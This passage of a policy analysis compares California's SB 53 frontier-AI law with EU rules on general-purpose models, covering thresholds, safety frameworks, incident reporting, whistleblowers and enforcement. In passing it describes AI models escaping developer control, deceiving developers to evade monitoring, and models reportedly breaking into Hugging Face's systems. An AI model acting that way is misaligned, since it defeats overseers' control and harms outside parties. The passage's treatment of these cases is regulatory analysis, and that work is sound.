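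Software security is the closest comparison, because security flaws are usually fixed by changing the software. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to supply security updates and to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. Its definition of substantial modification has the same structure as the AI Act's, and Schnurr recommends following the Commission's draft guidance on that definition. Under the guidance, an update is substantial if it brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, such as a new route for attackers. This approach would suit agents, since a vendor that faces a full assessment after every update may delay fixing faults.

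But security also depends on independent researchers, who look for flaws in software that anyone can buy. They cannot test the loan assistant with one lender's memory in it. An authority would need the vendor's records. The Act requires vendors to keep the logs they control for at least six months, about as long as the drift against self-employed applicants would take to show up. The Commission could recommend a longer period in its monitoring guidance, due by September 2027.

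## California's law on frontier models

California has no counterpart to the EU's product framework, so its law on the most capable AI models gives some idea of what the EU might have done without one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It puts duties on the companies that develop models. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, says this distinguishes it from bills aimed at businesses that use AI.

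### A vetoed bill and its successor

In 2024 the California legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut the models down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Eight California members of Congress urged Newsom to veto the bill, and he did.

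Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which they published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025). They drew on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy, according to the National Law Review. Their consumer product was tobacco, whose makers had hidden their own research on its dangers. The EU had borrowed inspection procedures from product regulation. The Californian experts instead drew a lesson about the danger of company secrecy, and recommended that companies disclose what they know and that others check it, an approach they called "trust but verify".

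In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow these recommendations, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the expanded bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

### Who has duties

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces in full, covers foundation models, meaning models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the European Commission but would have no duties under the Californian thresholds.

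Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Legislators wanted to spare smaller companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up with little revenue could spend billions of investors' money on the most capable model in the world and have no duty to publish a safety framework. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the thresholds every year, starting by January 2027.

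The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

1. Given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight.
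3. Escaped the control of its developer or user.

Biased shortlists and sexual deepfakes are therefore outside the law, however many people they harm.

### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally. The law does not limit how dangerous a model may be, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that loosens a limit as its models get close to it, as OpenAI has done, would now have to justify the change publicly, but only after making it.

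Turning promises into legal duties gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can break a promise to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a named test, but it can hardly break a promise of "appropriate safeguards". How detailed the frameworks should be is one of the main open questions in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, on how to implement the law.

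Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list, among other things, the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and state how much third parties were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. This exception largely answers the objection in the R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* that publication could expose such information. About every three months, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use.

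### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
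2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the state said the breach did not meet this definition, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill. The definition is too narrow for a law meant to produce evidence, since near misses are among the best evidence. Airlines, for example, must report near-collisions between aircraft even if everyone lands safely.

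The law also protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow coverage to late amendments. An engineer who trains models and notices a suppressed test result would probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

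Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

### Enforcement and the threat from Washington

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards. The suit also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance'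 in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim that California could have brought without SB 53.

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Congress could override all three, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed writing the three laws into federal law and then barring states from having their own (Institute for Security and Technology, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). On 23 July members of the House of Representatives from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's sponsor lists SB 53 among the laws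 it would displace, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The commentary also warns that the ban on state laws could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties.

A draft Senate bill would also have overridden state AI laws, while giving the federal government power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, among others.

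SB 53 therefore remains in force, and California is more likely to add to it than to repeal it. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside checks, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 7 December legislators introduced several bills for 2027, one of which would limit the computing power that companies may use for some purposes (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects another, AB 1, to pass and to bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

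### The two sets of rules compared

SB 53 has no equivalent to the EU's high-risk rules, so it is fairer to compare it with the EU's rules for general-purpose models, including the Code of Practice.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers duties | Training above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations |
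| Whether a purpose must be stated | Yes, in a public report, but no duty depends on it | Yes, in documentation for companies that build on the model, but no duty depends on it |
| Who judges the risk | The developer, under its own published framework | The provider, under its own framework, which the AI Office receives in full |
| Before release | Publish a report; no approval needed | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and send the AI Office a report; no approval needed |
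| After an incident | Report within 15 days or 24 hours, mostly after deaths, injuries or very large losses | Report within 2 to 15 days, including after serious cybersecurity breaches |

The EU and California regulate these models in similar ways, even though only the EU started from a product framework. Both use a compute threshold to help decide which companies have the heaviest duties, but California adds a revenue test. Both let companies set their own limits on risk, and neither requires an authority to approve a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating these models through published safety frameworks. Since the two sets of rules are so similar, the product framework cannot explain much of how either regulates the models themselves.

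California's law was also path-dependent, but it was shaped by companies' earlier choices rather than by earlier law. According to the statute's findings, the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and the law made them compulsory. The risks it covers (weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) are roughly those that the companies had chosen to test for.

### Timing, legal powers and politics

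The most visible difference is that California never made its duties depend on a model's purpose, probably because of timing. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using general-purpose chatbots, and nobody drafting a law on them would have started from a single intended use. The EU's drafters did so in 2021, but lawmakers dropped the idea when they wrote the chapter on models in 2023. Timing doesn't explain why they kept intended purpose for high-risk systems, or why they relied on it again when they redefined safety components in 2026, and they seem to have inherited the concept from earlier law.

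California did without the rest of the EU's product safety system, such as harmonised standards and the CE mark, because its legal powers are different. Those tools serve the EU's internal market, which, as Kaminski and Selbst note, was also the legal justification for the AI Act. A US state can legislate directly for its residents' safety, and it has no internal borders across which a CE mark would ease trade. But Congress can override state laws, and companies challenge compulsory disclosure in court as a violation of free speech.

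Politics best explains the lack of outside checks. California's legislature had no product framework, yet it passed SB 1047, which would have required audits and a shutdown mechanism, and only a veto stopped it. An earlier version of SB 53 also required yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted version does not. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes SB 53's focus on transparency partly to the dispute over SB 1047, whose liability rules SB 53 left out. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53.

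There is a reasonable case for the lighter version. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues accept that acting early could entrench bad policies and acting late could leave people exposed. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. That argument would be stronger if the law's definition of an incident had let the state collect evidence about the Hugging Face breach.

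### Where the inherited framework matters

The product framework makes a clearer difference to ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, which SB 53 leaves to other laws. If the 60-person firm's recruiter ranks applicants with a general chatbot, someone has to decide under the AI Act whether hiring was part of the chatbot's intended purpose and who counts as its provider. In California, rules in force since October 2025 apply employment discrimination law to automated tools. The firm is responsible if its ranking discriminates unlawfully, whatever the chatbot's maker intended, and must keep related records for four years. Federal law similarly requires a lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

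These laws regulate the decision rather than the tool, so they apply whatever the tool's purpose. But they mostly work after the harm, and a rejected applicant rarely has enough information to suspect discrimination. The EU also has anti-discrimination laws, and the AI Act was meant to add a check before sale. That check causes the Act's difficulties with general-purpose tools, so California avoids them partly by attempting less.

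The inherited framework also affects when duties begin. The AI Act's duties, like those in product law, start mainly at release, so whether they apply to breaches during tests is disputed. SB 53 expressly covers development and internal use, perhaps partly because it was written later. By 2025, legislators could see that companies were using unreleased models. The EU's reporting duty is also uncertain because it depends on how one definition is read, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The institute adds that OpenAI did not report another incident in May 2026, which involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

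The Hugging Face breach exposed a different gap in each jurisdiction's rules. California's law applied to the laboratory but required far more damage than the breach caused. The EU's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act may not apply before a model is released. California could close its gap by rewriting one definition. The EU's exemption covers all AI systems and models in development, so lawmakers would probably need a separate rule for the most capable models.
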